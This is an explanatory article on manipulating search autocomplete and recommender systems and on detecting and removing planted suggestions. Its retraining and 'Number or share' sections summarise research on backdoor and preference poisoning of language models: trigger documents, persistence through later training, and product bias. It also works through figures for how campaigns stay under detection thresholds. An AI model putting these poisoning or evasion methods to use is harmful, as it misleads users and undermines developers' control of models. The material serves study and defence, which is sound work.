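If 58 friends each search for the café once a day, the total is 58 after one day and 110 after two, then rises more and more slowly towards 580. It can't go higher, because at 580 it loses 58 a day, which is as much as the friends add. With an entry threshold of 400, the café's phrase joins the list on the twelfth day.

The friends stop when the total is almost 580. Over the next four days it falls to 522, 470, 423 and 381, so the phrase drops out on the fourth day.

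Real users can prevent this. At a total of 400, the system takes away 40 a day, so the phrase stays on the list if real users search for it at least 40 times a day. With 39 a day, the total would sink towards 390 and the phrase would eventually drop out. In general, a suggestion survives if:

daily organic use ≥ (1 − share kept each day) × entry threshold

Fewer real searches or a bigger campaign would only delay the phrase's disappearance. With 30 real searches a day, the phrase would drop out on the tenth day. If 116 friends had built the total up to 1,160 and nobody else searched, it would last until the eleventh day, just a week longer than with 58 friends.

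The rate the operator chooses can matter more. If the system kept 99% of each total from one day to the next, a total of 580 would stay above 400 for 36 days, and four real searches a day would then hold it at about 400. Competing queries would also have larger totals, though. A plain count of the past seven days drops old searches much faster. Under that count, 58 searches a day add up to 406, but the count falls to 348 after one day without them.

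*Fast Data in the Era of Big Data* (2012) describes how Twitter's live system for suggesting related searches periodically reduced the weight of every query and deleted those that fell below a threshold, which also saved memory. It did the same with pairs of queries from the same session. New suggestions could appear within minutes, because the system saved its results every five minutes and the servers that displayed them checked for updates every minute.

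### When being shown keeps a suggestion alive

If the system counts a tap on a suggestion as a search, the 40 real searches can come from people who hadn't thought of the café until they saw it suggested. Their taps can then keep the phrase on the list.

Suppose five people a day search for the café unprompted, and another 45 would tap the suggestion if they saw it. If the phrase has never been on the list, its total settles at 50, far below the threshold of 400. Once the friends have pushed it past the threshold, it gets 50 real searches a day and its total settles at 500. The phrase can therefore stay on the list indefinitely after the campaign, although it would never have got there on unprompted searches alone.

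Deleting the friends' searches afterwards would change little, because thirty days after they stop, those searches contribute only about 25 to the total and strangers have supplied the rest. Hiding the phrase for a few days would work better, because nobody could tap it. Without taps, a total of 500 falls to 378 in three days, and the phrase would not return by itself.

The number of taps depends heavily on the phrase's place in the list. At Yandex, the first place received 51% of clicks on suggestions and the tenth about 2.5%. A laboratory experiment estimated that people choose a suggestion in 29% of their searches. At that rate, about 270 people a day must see the list for a phrase in first place to get 40 taps, compared with about 5,500 for a phrase in tenth place. A phrase that barely passes the threshold will therefore often drop off the list, while one at the top can stay there with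 a small audience. This assumes that people like the phrase as much as an ordinary suggestion, which may overstate the appeal of the café's phrase.

### How much of this researchers have observed

*On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion* (Mitra, Shokouhi and colleagues, 2014) analysed about 1.6 million Bing queries. People used the second suggestion less than 40% as often as the first. The first suggestion may have been better, so the data could not show how much of the difference came from its position.

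In *An Eye-tracking Study of User Interactions with Query Auto Completion* (2014), Hofmann, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft recorded where 25 people looked while doing search tasks. In about half the tasks, the search engine showed its suggestions in random order. Participants chose the top suggestion in 16.3% of searches with the normal order and 16.9% with the random order, and none of them noticed a difference. Much of the top suggestion's advantage evidently comes from its position.

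The estimated probability that a participant used any suggestion fell from 29% to 19% when the order was random. The drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.075), but it fits the idea that people turn away from a list that doesn't help them. Some participants also ignored the list and typed the whole query. Every suggestion in the random lists was one the search engine had already chosen for that prefix, so the experiment doesn't show that people would tap the name of an unrelated business just because it came first.

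Position bias also affects recommender systems. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues, 2018) examined ten million recommendations of research articles, some shown in shuffled order. Readers clicked the top positions more often, regardless of how relevant the articles were.

These studies show that a good position brings clicks, but not that the clicks then keep an item in its position. Hiemstra calls this full cycle, from position to clicks and back, a "destructive feedback loop" but argues for it without measuring it. The best figure Hiemstra cites concerns "are Jews evil", which Google removed from its suggestions in 2016. People asked such questions about 10% less often in the 12 months after the removal than in the 12 months before. *Hidden hate* (2019), a report on antisemitic searches, likewise concludes that Google's suggestions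 had led some people to make searches they might not otherwise have made.

Such a comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the news. Even if removing the suggestion caused the whole drop, the comparison suggests a weak feedback loop, because about 90% of the searches continued. If showing a query adds only 10 searches to every 90, the query can reach 40 searches a day only if people would have made 36 of them anyway. A planted brand name would depend much more on being shown, since few people search for it unprompted, but this figure doesn't measure how many strangers would tap it.

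An earlier case is less convincing. *Web searches may sacrifice accuracy for popularity* (2010), a press release from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, describes a year of Google data on nanotechnology. By August 2009, "nanotechnology in medicine" was the top suggestion, although it was only the sixth most popular search on the subject. The researchers attributed the rise of health to a "self-reinforcing spiral". But growing public interest in health could have produced the same trend, and a strong spiral should eventually have made the top suggestion the most popular search.

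Data on manipulated suggestions also don't show how long the effect lasts once the manipulation stops. Wang and colleagues report that about 3.7% of manipulated suggestions were new each day. If the total number was stable, the average suggestion stayed for about 27 days. Both this estimate and the 34 days they measured directly may include time when clients were still paying.

An operator can weaken the loop by giving a tap less weight than a typed search. Twitter's system, for example, linked two queries more weakly when a user clicked on two hashtags than when the user typed both queries.

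### Links between items

A link in a recommender can weaken even if the site never reduces old counts. In the earlier example, 162 false joint visits put the Harbour Café's page just ahead of the aquarium's on the list beside the lighthouse museum. The café's page then had 262 views. If one more visitor viewed the café's page but not the museum's, the café would drop off the list again, because the site divides joint views by a measure of each page's popularity.

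To keep its place in the list beside the museum page, the café would need about three in ten of its new visitors to view the museum page too. The list helps, because anyone who clicks on the café there has viewed both pages and adds a genuine joint visit. Unless the site excludes clicks on its own recommendations, they can turn a false link into a real one. A link that attracts no clicks weakens as the café becomes popular with people who never view the museum page.

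### Retraining and old logs

A trained model has no total that shrinks every day. Its weights stay as they are until the developer updates or replaces them.

If the developer trains a new model from scratch, starting with random weights, the effect lasts only if the new training data still contain the coordinated input. A company that trains on the latest three months of logs will drop that input after three months, while one that reuses all its old logs will include it every time. Anthropic may keep a rated conversation for up to five years, long enough for it to be used in training several models.

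The old model's output can also carry the effect forward if the developer trains the new model on it, as GitHub did with Copilot.

Many developers continue to train an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, because this is much cheaper. The planted behaviour then remains until training on newer data removes it. A company can also return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, but this also discards everything else the model has learned since.

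### Number or share

Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned data an attack needs mainly as a share of the model's training data. On that view, a larger dataset offers more protection because the same number of poisoned examples makes up a smaller share of it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained most of the larger models on proportionally more text. Into the training data they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, a short string of characters. They measured success by how much less predictable the model's text became after the trigger.

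The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than twentyfold difference.

The result was similar in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. According to a formula they fitted to these results, a dataset 100 times larger needs only about 17% more poisoned examples to reach 80% success. They caution that other formulas might fit equally well.

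They suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text. The choice of trigger probably matters too. Ordinary text hardly ever contains such a string, so adding more of it would do little to change how the model responds to the trigger. Hardt and colleagues' theory about marked résumés predicts the same.

In a shared count, ordinary searches on a popular subject such as "best coffee" add to competitors' totals, so the poisoned share of the input matters more than the absolute number of poisoned entries. The absolute number matters more for an invented phrase, because millions of other users may add nothing that competes with it.

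### How clean training wears the effect down

Souly and colleagues also continued to train some poisoned models on clean data. In one test, they gave a model with 6.9 billion parameters five batches of poisoned text near the end of its training, followed by nearly a thousand clean batches. The attack's success declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so going from 10 to 100 clean batches weakened it about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. This effect faded more and more slowly, whereas a running total that keeps 90% of its value each day loses about half every week.

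How the researchers had mixed in the poison also affected how long the effect lasted. Three models that all responded to the trigger almost perfectly at first lost that response at different speeds. One declined faster than another early on but retained more of the response after 3,000 steps. The strength of an effect when the input stops is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last. Souly and colleagues could not explain the pattern.

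The effect can fade if the model is later trained on enough clean data. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success to nearly zero.

Examples that contradict the planted behaviour seem to work far faster. To correct the GPT-3.5 Turbo model that had learned to switch to German, the researchers trained it on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these brought the attack's success rate below 30%. The two tests used different models and attacks, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the gap is very large. It also fits Hillel and colleagues' finding that ordinary ratings on other subjects did little to weaken a planted claim.

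For a suggestion system, the most useful organic input comes from people in the situation the poisoning targeted. If a code editor has learned to suggest an outdated payment library for booking pages, programmers who reject it while building those pages will probably correct the model, even if nobody at the company knows about the campaign. A much larger number of programmers working on games might have little effect.

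### Poison that survived later training

Developers first train a chatbot on a huge collection of general text, mostly from the web. After this stage, called pretraining, which is the longest, they train it on sample conversations and on preferences between replies. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining text survive the later stages. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned.

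Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after training ended. One made the model write gibberish after a trigger, in some models nearly every time, and it still worked when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned. Another made the model repeat its private instructions. The attack that failed was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, but ordinary safety training overwrote it.

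The remaining attack is the closest to what a café owner would want. Zhang and colleagues added conversations in which an assistant always preferred one product to another, such as HP printers to Epson, or always gave the same wrong fact. After the later training, the models still tended to give the planted answers, including to questions that were not in the poisoned text. The attack needed no trigger, so anyone who asked about those products could receive the biased answer.

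The safety training contained many harmful requests and refusals but probably little about printers, which may be why the product preference remained when the other effect disappeared. The amount of poison was also large, at 100 million tokens for 100 comparisons, or an average of at least a million tokens each. Zhang and colleagues tested smaller amounts only for the gibberish attack, so the minimum needed for a product preference is unknown.

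*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites Zhang and colleagues and Souly and colleagues as evidence that the effects of poisoning survive later training. Zhang and colleagues do show this, but Souly and colleagues write that they did not test realistic later training, and their simplified version removed most of the effect.

### What applies to typed input

Both papers concern documents that a developer collects, not words that people type into a product. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens of text written for the purpose. Someone who rates replies or types on a phone keyboard has much less influence over the training data. Training on users' conversations is closer to what the papers studied, because people can put long passages into a chat, but the developer may filter or shorten them first. Anthropic, which worked with Souly and colleagues on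 the study, also limits the finding to simple triggers and low-stakes behaviour.

The figure of 250 therefore can't be used to estimate how many searches, accepts or ratings would be enough. It does weaken the common assumption that a product with hundreds of millions of users is safe because each person's input is a small share of the total. That assumption is reasonable for busy subjects, where other people's input competes directly. For rare subjects, the developer would need another protection, such as a limit on each account's input or a minimum number of separate users.

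The evidence on later training probably applies more widely, since continued training changes the weights in much the same way wherever the data came from. Planted behaviour can last long after the input stops if nothing contradicts it. Deleting the input then does not change the model in use, because its weights have already changed.

| Where the input is stored | How soon the effect appears | What sustains it | What ends it | Does deleting the input undo it? |
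|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counts | Minutes to days | Enough real searches or taps to match the daily loss | Fading, stronger competitors or removal | Yes, after a recount, unless real users now sustain it |
| Links between items | One or two days on the sites tested in 2017 | Real visitors who view both items | Fading, or visits to one item without the other | Yes, after a recount, unless real visits now sustain it |
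| One person's history or memory | The next search or chat | The saved entry, when a related subject comes up | Newer activity or deletion | Usually, unless an old chat or another record contains the same content |
| Weights that the developer keeps training | Hours at Cursor, longer elsewhere | New coordinated input, or a lack of contrary examples | Contrary examples, long clean training or a return to an earlier version | No |
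| Weights trained from scratch for each release | Often months | Old logs or the old model's output in the new training data | A new model trained without either | Only in the next model, if its data contain no other copy |

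## Detecting coordinated input

Deleting coordinated input does not restore a model that has already learned from it, so operators have good reason to catch it early. They can reject requests on arrival, link accounts that behave alike, give suspicious input less weight, and check suggestions before showing them. Search companies describe their checks on finished suggestions in general terms but say very little about how they recognise coordinated searches, so most of the detail comes from outside researchers.

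### Rate limits and bot checks

A rate limit caps how many requests one account or internet address can send in a given time. It stops a program that sends thousands of searches an hour, but not a campaign that spreads its searches thinly across many computers. Each hacked computer in the South Korean gaming cafés ran only about two searches a day, and a limit low enough to stop them would also block ordinary customers.

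A bot check tests whether a person or a program is sending the requests. The best-known kind is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easier for people than for programs. It can't stop paid searchers, because they are people. The company that Wang and colleagues hired for a test told them its campaigns were hard to detect because the searchers were people.

An operator can also give a suspected program false information instead of blocking it. Some search marketers believe Google did this on a large scale in September 2026. Their evidence comes from rank trackers, programs that search Google repeatedly to record where clients' websites appear in the results. *Google feeds rank trackers swapped results on 8% of pages, Nozzle finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from Nozzle, which sells rank tracking. Many of Nozzle's requests began to fail on September 13. A week later, some of the requests that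 succeeded returned normal-looking pages with the usual websites replaced by others. Nozzle classed 8.0% of pages since September 13 as altered, compared with 0.17% before. On 58.6% of the altered pages, a website it was tracking had dropped out of the first ten results.

Nozzle's *Google Plays Dumb* describes another kind of page, where the search results matched only part of the query. For "easy strawberry jam", Google's AI summary still gave a recipe, but the results below it were for the word "easy", including a television series of that name. Such pages made up 13.9% of those checked since September 16, up from 0.06% before, and peaked at 39.9% on September 28. In 86% of cases, the next check of the same search was normal.

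Google has made no public statement, and Nozzle infers Google's intentions from the pages its own programs received. The swapped results followed a wave of blocking, which suggests a deliberate response to bots, but outsiders can't rule out a fault. The search journalist Barry Schwartz assumes the real targets are AI bots and SerpApi, a company that sells data from search results. Both sets of figures concern search results, not autocomplete. If Google can recognise automated searches well enough to alter their results, it could presumably also leave them out of its query counts, but nobody has shown whether it does.

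### Linking accounts that act alike

Thirty accounts that each search once for the Harbour Café look ordinary individually, but less so if all thirty also searched for a particular plumber, van-hire firm and payday lender in the same week. Sellers of manipulated suggestions leave overlaps like this in the query log because they use the same workers and machines for many clients.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Promotion Campaigns in Query Auto Completion*, used these overlaps to find campaigns in the logs of a commercial search engine, which Wang and colleagues identify as Yahoo. They found that manipulators had submitted promotional queries many times to move them up the autocomplete list. Their method uses a bipartite graph that links each user to the queries they searched for. Starting from confirmed cases, it passes suspicion along the links to users, then to the other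 queries those users made, and so on.

In a simplified example, staff at a search company have confirmed that a campaign promoted the phrase "best coffee in Millbrook Harbour Café", so that phrase has a fixed score of 1. All other phrases start at 0. Each user's score is the average score of the phrases they searched for, and each other phrase's score is the average score of the users who searched for it. Three accounts searched only for the café phrase and "van hire Millbrook Speedy Vans". Each account gets 0.5, so the van phrase also gets 0.5. In the next round, the accounts and the van phrase all rise to 0.75.

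A Millbrook resident who searched for the café phrase and nine ordinary ones, including "Millbrook weather", scores only 0.1. If 49 people with a score of 0 also searched for "Millbrook weather", that phrase scores 0.002. Unlike "Millbrook weather", the van phrase now looks like part of a campaign.

Liu and colleagues also extended the method from phrases to the product or business behind them, and report that large-scale manual labelling confirmed its effectiveness. Wang and colleagues call the study a moderate success because it inspected only about 3,000 terms. They also say it relied on cookies to recognise users, so a manipulator who keeps changing identity could weaken the links. They were presenting a rival method, so they had a reason to stress these weaknesses. Still, the method needs private logs, so nobody outside a search company can use it or check how well it works today.

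The same idea has worked on other kinds of site. Li, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Detecting Promotion Campaigns in Community Question Answering*, linked users of a Chinese question-and-answer website to the web addresses, phone numbers and social media accounts in their answers. A spammer can open a new account but still has to tell customers how to get in touch. Their method detected campaigns better than several existing methods on more than 6 million entries. The business name has the same role in a search suggestion as the phone number has in an answer, because a campaign has to name the business to promote it.

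Real data often contain few confirmed cases and many missing links. To deal with this, Yuli Liu (2022), in *Signed Latent Factors for Spamming Activity Detection*, adapts matrix factorization, the method that learns hidden features from ratings. Each user and each target, such as a web page, gets one set of features for normal activity and another for spam. From these, one version of the method calculates a normal signal N and a spam signal S for every pair, both between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the features to make these values high:

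- N × (1 − S) for pairs linked by genuine activity
- (1 − N) × S for pairs linked by known spam
- (1 − N) × (1 − S) for pairs with no link

If N is 0.2 and S is 0.7, the values are 0.06, 0.56 and 0.24, so spam fits best. The approach did better than earlier ones on data from social media and a web forum, but Liu did not test it on autocomplete.

An operator can also look for a distorted result before it looks at any account. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, measure how far a product's ratings in one period differ from their usual pattern, then subtract the difference that chance would produce on average. Only after fixing this number, d, do they look at who took part:

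account's score = sum of (its ratings in each period × d for that period)

Suppose a paid account rates five products, each with a d of 0.3. The account's score is 1.5. An equally active customer rates products with d values of 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, and scores 0.

The researchers tested this by adding simulated manipulative accounts to old Amazon reviews. They measured the probability that a manipulative account would score higher than an ordinary one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The probability rose from 0.500 to 0.797 as they spread the same false reviews over fewer accounts. In another test, with two types of manipulation, adding a check for accounts that repeatedly acted together raised the probability to 0.874. An operator could use such scores to decide which accounts to examine first, but automatic bans would affect many honest customers.

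Guo, Hu and Zhang exclude one-off campaigns and disposable accounts, which leave no pattern of reuse. Thirty friends who have only ever promoted the Harbour Café would therefore be hard to catch this way. All these methods come from researchers, and search companies have not said whether they use anything similar.

### Giving suspicious input less weight

An operator can give less weight to searches from suspicious accounts instead of blocking them. In the earlier example of a rare prefix, 58 accounts that each searched once a day added 406 searches a week, enough to overtake a suggestion with 400. If the system counted each of their searches as 0.2, they would add only about 81, and the group would need 286 accounts to overtake the suggestion. An honest user whose account was wrongly flagged would lose some influence over the list but could still search as usual.

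Platforms have documented a few measures of this kind. For example, phone keyboards use clipping, and Twitter gives less weight to clicks on hashtags. For search suggestions, Wang and colleagues cite a report that Google monitors spam and keeps changing its algorithm to make manipulation harder, but this doesn't show how Google weighs individual searches.

Ignoring suspicious searches is safer than penalizing the phrase they promote. If a search engine removed every phrase that attracted a campaign, a rival could get rid of the café's genuine suggestion by running an obvious campaign to promote it. Something similar may have happened by accident in Brent Payne's first experiment, when an existing suggestion disappeared after paid workers searched for it.

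### Checking the suggestion itself

Hazen and colleagues at Microsoft describe how search companies usually check suggestions. People label queries from the log as problematic or not, then train a model to hold back suggestions similar to the problematic ones. This works best when the words themselves are objectionable, but a promotional suggestion can look harmless. One of their examples is "you should invest in dogecoin", which promotes a cryptocurrency. A campaign could have planted it, but large numbers of enthusiasts could also have typed it.

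Wang and colleagues' detector looks for signs of manipulation in the suggestion and its search results, so it needs no query log. It first uses word embeddings to check whether the suggestion fits the typed text. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that are similar for words that appear in similar contexts, such as "casino" and "gambling". The detector then compares the search results for the typed text with the results for the full suggestion.

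The table shows the main features. The F-score measures how well each feature alone separated manipulated suggestions from legitimate ones, and a perfect score is 1.

| Check | What it measures | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Language | How poorly the least fitting suggested word matches the typed words | 0.741 |
| Language | How rare the suggested words are | 0.653 |
| Language | Overall similarity between the suggestion and the typed text | 0.597 |
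| Search results | Whether the suggested words become prominent in the titles only once they are in the query | 0.808 |
| Search results | Overlap between the websites in the two sets of results | 0.782 |
| Search results | Change in the number of results | 0.745 |
| Search results | Difference in the popularity of the websites | 0.632 |

The detector calculates the overlap between websites as:

overlap = (1 − p) × (A₁ + p × A₂ + p² × A₃ + …)

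A₁ is 1 if both lists start with the same website and 0 otherwise. A₂ is the share of the first two websites that the lists have in common, A₃ the share of the first three, and so on. The researchers set p to 0.9, so agreement near the top counts most. The average overlap was 0.08 for manipulated suggestions and 0.33 for legitimate ones.

The main example starts with the typed text "online backup free download". Google suggested adding "norton" or "strongvault" in front of it. Each full phrase differs from the typed text by only one word, so the overall similarity is high, but neither name has much in common with words like "backup" and "free". The language check therefore marked both suggestions as suspicious. In the search results for the typed text alone, Norton appeared often among the first 20, as a popular backup product should, but Strongvault did not appear in the first 100. The detector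 therefore cleared the Norton suggestion and flagged the Strongvault one, which led to a website that offered malware.

Checking the language first cut the number of pairs of typed text and suggestion that needed searches from 114 million to about 1 million. Comparing search results then flagged 460,000 of those, or 0.4% of the original total. With both steps, one computer process would need about three weeks for all 114 million pairs at the measured speeds. Running searches for every pair would take more than five years and was only slightly more accurate in tests.

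Wang and colleagues also suggest that search engines look in their logs for phrases with the same structure. This would catch few campaigns, judging by their own figures. About 4,150 flagged suggestions had a distinctive structure, such as a description followed by "by" and a web address, but another 384,000 just had a name before or after the subject, as a huge number of genuine searches do.

### How far the accuracy figures can be trusted

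In a test with 150 manipulated suggestions and 300 legitimate ones, Wang and colleagues measured a precision of 96.23% (the share of flagged suggestions that were manipulated) and a recall of 95.63% (the share of manipulated suggestions that were flagged). The detector therefore caught about 143 of the manipulated suggestions and wrongly flagged about 6 of the legitimate ones.

A third of the suggestions in that test were manipulated. Suppose the real share is 0.4%, so that a million suggestions include 4,000 manipulated ones. With the same error rates, a detector would catch about 3,800 of them but also flag about 18,700 legitimate suggestions, so only about 17% of its flags would be correct.

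The actual detector must have done better, since it flagged only 0.4% of all pairs. Its language check removed over 99% of the pairs before the detector compared search results. The precision then depends on how often that comparison wrongly flags a legitimate suggestion that already looks odd. The table assumes that the comparison flagged 460,000 of a million suspicious pairs and caught 95.6% of the manipulated ones.

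| Odd-looking but legitimate suggestions wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1.9% | 98% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 51% |

The 300 legitimate test cases can't show which row is closest to the truth. The researchers took them from the first three suggestions for popular keywords and kept only cases they had confirmed as legitimate. Most were probably much easier to recognise than an unfamiliar business with a few loyal customers. For a separate test of the language check, they chose pairs that someone could tell apart without seeing the search results.

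Reviewers checked 1,000 flagged cases by hand and judged 95.4% of them to be manipulated, which would put the detector near the top of the table. But they relied on much the same signs as the detector, so they probably repeated many of its mistakes.

Another weakness of the sample is that the researchers took 100 cases from each category, so gambling, with 454 flagged suggestions, counted as much as shopping, with nearly 33,000. They also checked only flagged cases, so the result doesn't measure how many manipulated suggestions the detector missed. Query logs, or sellers' order lists that weren't used to train the detector, would provide much better evidence.

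The study may now be harder to repeat from outside Google. It collected 1.6 million pages of search results automatically, and Google may respond to automated requests with altered pages. If a page reflected only part of the query, an ordinary suggestion could seem to change the results completely, and the detector might flag it. Researchers would at least have to repeat each search on another day.

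### Telling news from a campaign

When a fire breaks out in Millbrook, hundreds of people may search for the same words within minutes, including many who have never searched for the town before. A coordinated campaign to plant a suggestion can produce the same pattern. The search company wants to suggest the news query quickly and keep the planted one out of its suggestions, but it can't tell them apart by search counts alone.

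Genuine surges are probably far more common than coordinated ones, so even a detector with a low error rate can have poor precision. Suppose 10,000 queries rise sharply in one day and campaigns caused 50 of those surges. A detector that catches 90% of coordinated surges and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones would flag 45 coordinated surges and nearly 500 genuine ones.

Looking for accounts that recur across surges helps somewhat, because a seller's workers take part in one surge after another, while each news event attracts a different crowd. But people who follow the news closely also take part in many surges. Guo, Hu and Zhang warn that a distorted result does not by itself prove coordination, and they exclude sudden changes in normal behaviour from the scope of their method.

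An operator could also check the web for news reports, which soon follow a real fire but usually don't follow a campaign for a café, and hold back a suspicious query until they appear. A delay of a few hours would hardly matter for the café, but people most need the suggestion about the fire during those hours. The rule would also be harder on small businesses, because a café can become popular by word of mouth without news coverage.

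Some surges mix genuine and coordinated searches. Fans may organise a campaign that attracts real curiosity, or a report about a strange suggestion may lead thousands of people to try it. In such cases, removing the coordinated searches from the count would be fairer than removing the suggestion, but the operator would need to know which searches were coordinated.

### What language models change

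Language models should make it easier to judge whether a suggestion fits. The word embeddings that Wang and colleagues trained covered only 36% of the distinct words in their data, though nearly all the missing words were rare. Their language check also flagged "b2b" (business to business) as out of place beside "products and services example", and only the search results showed that it belonged there. A current language model would probably detect the connection without them. But it would still have little information for judging a suggestion that names a café that opened last month.

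Language models also help manipulators by making web content easy to write. Wang and colleagues assumed that faking searches is much easier than producing a large amount of such content and getting it onto reputable sites. Manipulators still need sites that will publish the content, but a high number of search results is now weaker evidence that a phrase is genuine than it was in 2017.

Models can also give every fake account its own wording, which makes copied reviews or chat messages a less useful sign of coordination. Varied wording helps an attacker less with autocomplete. If a system counts exact phrases, a hundred variations on the café's name are a hundred phrases with one search each. A system that merges similar queries would add them together, so the operator would need to look for groups of accounts whose searches mean the same thing, not just those that use the same words.

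Searches that AI assistants make on people's behalf are automated but reflect real requests. If a thousand people ask the same assistant where to get coffee in Millbrook, it may send a thousand searches in nearly identical words. These would look coordinated even though each came from a different person's request. An operator that ignored them would miss real demand, but counting them all would give one assistant's wording a large influence on what everyone else sees.

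## Removing suggestions: company rules, human review and courts

If a detector misses coordinated searches, the search company can still block the resulting suggestion for its content or remove it after a complaint. Neither step requires the company to know whether the suggestion came from a campaign or from ordinary users.

### Google's rules

Google's automated systems try to block predictions that are violent, sexually explicit, hateful, disparaging or dangerous, or that lead to such content. Its rules also bar predictions that support or oppose a politician or party, make claims about the integrity of an election, or relate to health claims that could be medically hazardous. Predictions may not link a named person with disparaging or sensitive terms, or accuse anyone of a serious malevolent act without well-established evidence. Google may make exceptions, such as for artistic, historical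 or scientific content.

The systems also hold back predictions that are unlikely to lead to much reliable content. Google gives the example of an unconfirmed rumour after a major news event, where people might take a prediction as confirmation. This rule could stop some planted suggestions on obscure subjects, but it could also stop a genuine suggestion for a new café.

According to Google, when staff remove a prediction that got past these systems, they often use pattern-matching to find and remove close variants too. Removing predictions doesn't change the search results, and anyone can still type the whole query.

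"Best coffee in Millbrook Harbour Café" breaks none of these rules. Search Engine Land's *Google expanding types of predictions they remove from autocomplete* gives an older list of reasons for removal, which includes spam, close association with piracy, and valid legal requests. Google's current autocomplete rules don't mention spam by name, but Google Search's overall policies also apply.

The rules don't clearly cover a planted suggestion attacking the café either. "Harbour Café Millbrook food poisoning" names a business, while the rule on disparaging terms protects named individuals. Google's systems might block the phrase because they classify it as disparaging or find few reliable pages about it, but the owner couldn't count on that.

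### Why the words alone can mislead

Hazen and colleagues explain why such rules are hard to apply. The simplest tool is a block list. Moderators can add a reported query to it immediately, and the query stays blocked even if an updated model would let it through. But each entry blocks only one wording. Search companies therefore also use templates, such as a person's name followed by "is" and an insult, and trained models, which catch more bad queries but also block more harmless ones.

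The word "scum" is an insult after a person's name but harmless in "what is pond scum". "Prince william trash" looks like an attack on the prince, but probably comes from people in Prince William County, Virginia, looking for rubbish collection. "Stupid girl jennifer nettles" refers to a song. A system can avoid misjudging some of these queries by checking them against a database of songs, books and businesses. Google's older rules similarly allowed some sensitive titles if the prediction included a word such as "lyrics" or "book".

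Some suggestions are a problem only because of what the person has typed. Someone who types "why do teens" could be about to ask almost anything and may be upset to see "commit suicide" as a completion. A person who had typed the whole question would not be surprised to see those words. The filter therefore has to account for how much of the query the user typed, which Hazen and colleagues say is often hard to get right.

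The meaning of a phrase also depends on place. In the United States, "black and tan" is a beer cocktail, but in Ireland it is mainly a hostile name for the forces sent to suppress the independence movement. Reviewers who know only the American meaning would miss the hostile one. A company that works in many languages presumably faces thousands of such cases.

Other decisions depend on facts. "Serial killer" followed by a name is defamatory unless the person is one, so the system would need to check a trusted source before showing it. The right decision can also change over time. If a politician's insult is in the news, people may need the offensive words to find the story. Hazen and colleagues suggest that a search engine could allow such a query while the story is current and suppress it afterwards.

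Rare queries are harder still. Templates work well for short, common insults but miss many longer or unusual ones. Small groups of users make many of these rare queries, and some of the groups are trying to manipulate the system. A search engine could consider who usually makes a query, but this takes a lot of computing, raises privacy concerns, and might suppress some groups' searches more often than others'.

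### When one removal is not enough

Removing a suggestion opens a place for the next candidate, which may be just as bad. Hazen and colleagues describe an "N-strike rule", under which the system shows no suggestions for a prefix if the filter finds at least N problematic queries near the top of its list. They found that neither Google nor Bing offered any completions for "jews are", "muslims are" or "catholics are", though outsiders can't tell which mechanism was responsible.

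The rule protects people from offensive queries that the filter misses, but it also removes every harmless suggestion for the same prefix. A manipulator could therefore try to trigger the rule deliberately. If enough offensive searches about the Harbour Café triggered it, the café's genuine suggestions would disappear, even if the filter caught every insult.

Removing only the negative queries can distort the list in another way. Hazen and colleagues give the example of a divisive public figure whose completions begin with "is a liar", "is a joke" and "is evil". After filtering, they begin with "is back", "is right" and "is awesome". Each remaining query is acceptable, but the list now looks like publicity for that person. Hazen and colleagues suggest removing strongly positive queries too in such cases, leaving only neutral ones.

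### Reports from users

Users can report a bad suggestion to Google or Bing. Hazen and colleagues say that the companies usually remove reported suggestions promptly, but somebody has to see the suggestion first, and people mostly report the most obvious cases. Search companies may therefore also employ "red teams" to look for bad suggestions before the public finds them.

Reports can also reflect the views of the people who send them. If most of a search engine's users support one party, they may report insults against that party's politicians more often than insults against opposing politicians. Reviewers would then remove more of the insults against the majority's party, even if they judged every report fairly. To correct this, Hazen and colleagues recommend that the company also update its detection model to suppress the same kind of insult whoever the target is.

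For *Users’ Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (2026), Jhaver interviewed 20 regular users of search engines, asking open-ended questions and looking for common themes in the answers. Participants broadly agreed that search companies should at least remove plainly inappropriate suggestions, such as those that lead to illegal content. They found it much harder to say where the limit should be, because they also wanted access to diverse views.

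All 20 agreed that the reporting tools were hard to find. They wanted to know what happened to their reports and why, and to see the sources behind each suggestion. Many also asked for personal tools, such as word filters. These would help someone avoid unwanted suggestions, but the café's owner couldn't use them to change what customers see.

The study had only 20 participants, so it is better evidence of what people care about than of how common each opinion is. It also doesn't test whether easier reporting would improve the suggestions. More reports would probably uncover more bad suggestions, but they would also give reviewers more work and could include more false complaints.

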